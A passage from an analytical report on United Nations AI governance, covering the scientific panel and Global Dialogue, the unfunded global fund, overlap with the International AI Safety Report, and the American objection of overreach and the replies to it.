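Few governments would have disagreed with any of this before the meeting. None of the four areas concerns weapons or loss of control, although the panel had published its warning about loss of control five days earlier. The agenda partly explains the omission, because the Assembly had set up the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides, and safety was one subject among seven. Delegations had also had less than a week to absorb a dense report of nearly sixty pages.

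The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may produce a firmer outcome. Its co-chairs have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This would be the first text from the process that states had negotiated line by line, though it would still not be binding.

### The fund and the capacity network

After Geneva, poorer countries mainly lacked money. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing commitments to be "backed by financing & measurable progress". Guterres (2026) had called again for a global fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February, but in July the scientific panel still described it only as a proposal that might help. There is no sign that any government or company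 has paid into it since.

At the summit that adopted the Compact, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million company fund for AI education and training. That is about a third of the minimum the advisory body estimated its proposed fund would need for one year. A company that runs its own fund can choose the countries and courses, and it has little reason to pay for the skills a government would need to regulate it.

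The capacity network did not become an institution either. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly encouraged existing UN agencies to build AI skills within their own mandates and resources, and to use the findings of the panel and the Dialogue. The November brief at least weakens one objection to paying for more, which is that the whole fund would have paid for only a handful of large training runs. That matters less if poorer countries do not need to train frontier models.

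The four questions give a lopsided result for the new arrangements.

| Question | Catastrophic risk | Human rights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the UN named the harm or need? | Yes for loss of control, briefly for weapons, and not for military AI | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Has it given anyone a duty? | No | No new one | No, only an appeal for voluntary money |
| Does anyone check? | The panel reviews the evidence but cannot demand data | The same | The same |
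| Does anything follow from failure? | No | No | No |

The first row is much stronger than it was for the advisory body. The other three have barely changed.

### Two scientific reports with the same leader

When the UN created its panel, governments already had a scientific report on AI, commissioned by the countries that met at Bletchley in 2023 and chaired by Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and the report's secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute. Its natural audience is the AI summits that began at Bletchley, and the 2026 edition was meant to inform the one in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging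 Risks* (2026).

The UN panel reports to all 193 member states and covers much more than the older Safety Report, including farming, schools, languages and jobs. The Safety Report covers only what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. The two overlap heavily on these topics. The panel cited the Safety Report for several of its main points, including that outsiders largely depend on developers' goodwill for assurance that a system is safe, and that governments may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence.

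Some duplication between the panel and the Safety Report is worthwhile, because a country with no adviser on the Safety Report may trust a document written by a panel it helped appoint. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident was also new work. But governments that read the same warning about loss of control from both should not count it as two independent findings, because the same man leads both and one relies on the other.

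### The American objection and the replies

American opposition to a UN panel began under the Biden administration, which called the idea premature. In February 2026 the Trump administration's representative told the Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

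Several states answered her in the same debate. Spain, which had steered the resolution through the Assembly with Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can write the rules for alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated that developing countries deserved a fair role in shaping AI governance. Mexico praised the list's balance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and nine months later the panel devoted its second brief to it. Britain backed the panel but thought it would have to earn trust, and urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

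The charge of overreach is legally weak. Under the Charter, the General Assembly must initiate studies on human rights and economic cooperation. Such studies are most of the panel's work, and the United States included human rights in its list of core missions. The claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI is also hard to reconcile with a panel that is not allowed to make recommendations and a Dialogue that ends in a summary.

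The Americans had a better point about where such bodies lead. In several places, the panel's Preliminary Report went beyond describing evidence. The panel wrote that AI agents require action, that rapid international work on shared standards could reduce risks, and that a UN platform was "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A UN body that recommends a larger role for the UN invites suspicion, even if it is right. The panel could avoid some of that suspicion by setting out the options and the evidence for each, which its mandate allows.

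The panel's main practical weakness is that it needs information from companies based in the United States, the country that most opposes it. Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it in a personal capacity, but they cannot give it access to a laboratory's records. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found that the two leading AI powers moved further apart in the months around the Geneva meeting, which makes it less likely that both will help the panel.

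The General Assembly can revisit the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027, before the panel members' terms end in February 2029. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and 117 votes would be more than enough to keep both going, but they would not oblige anyone to fund either one.
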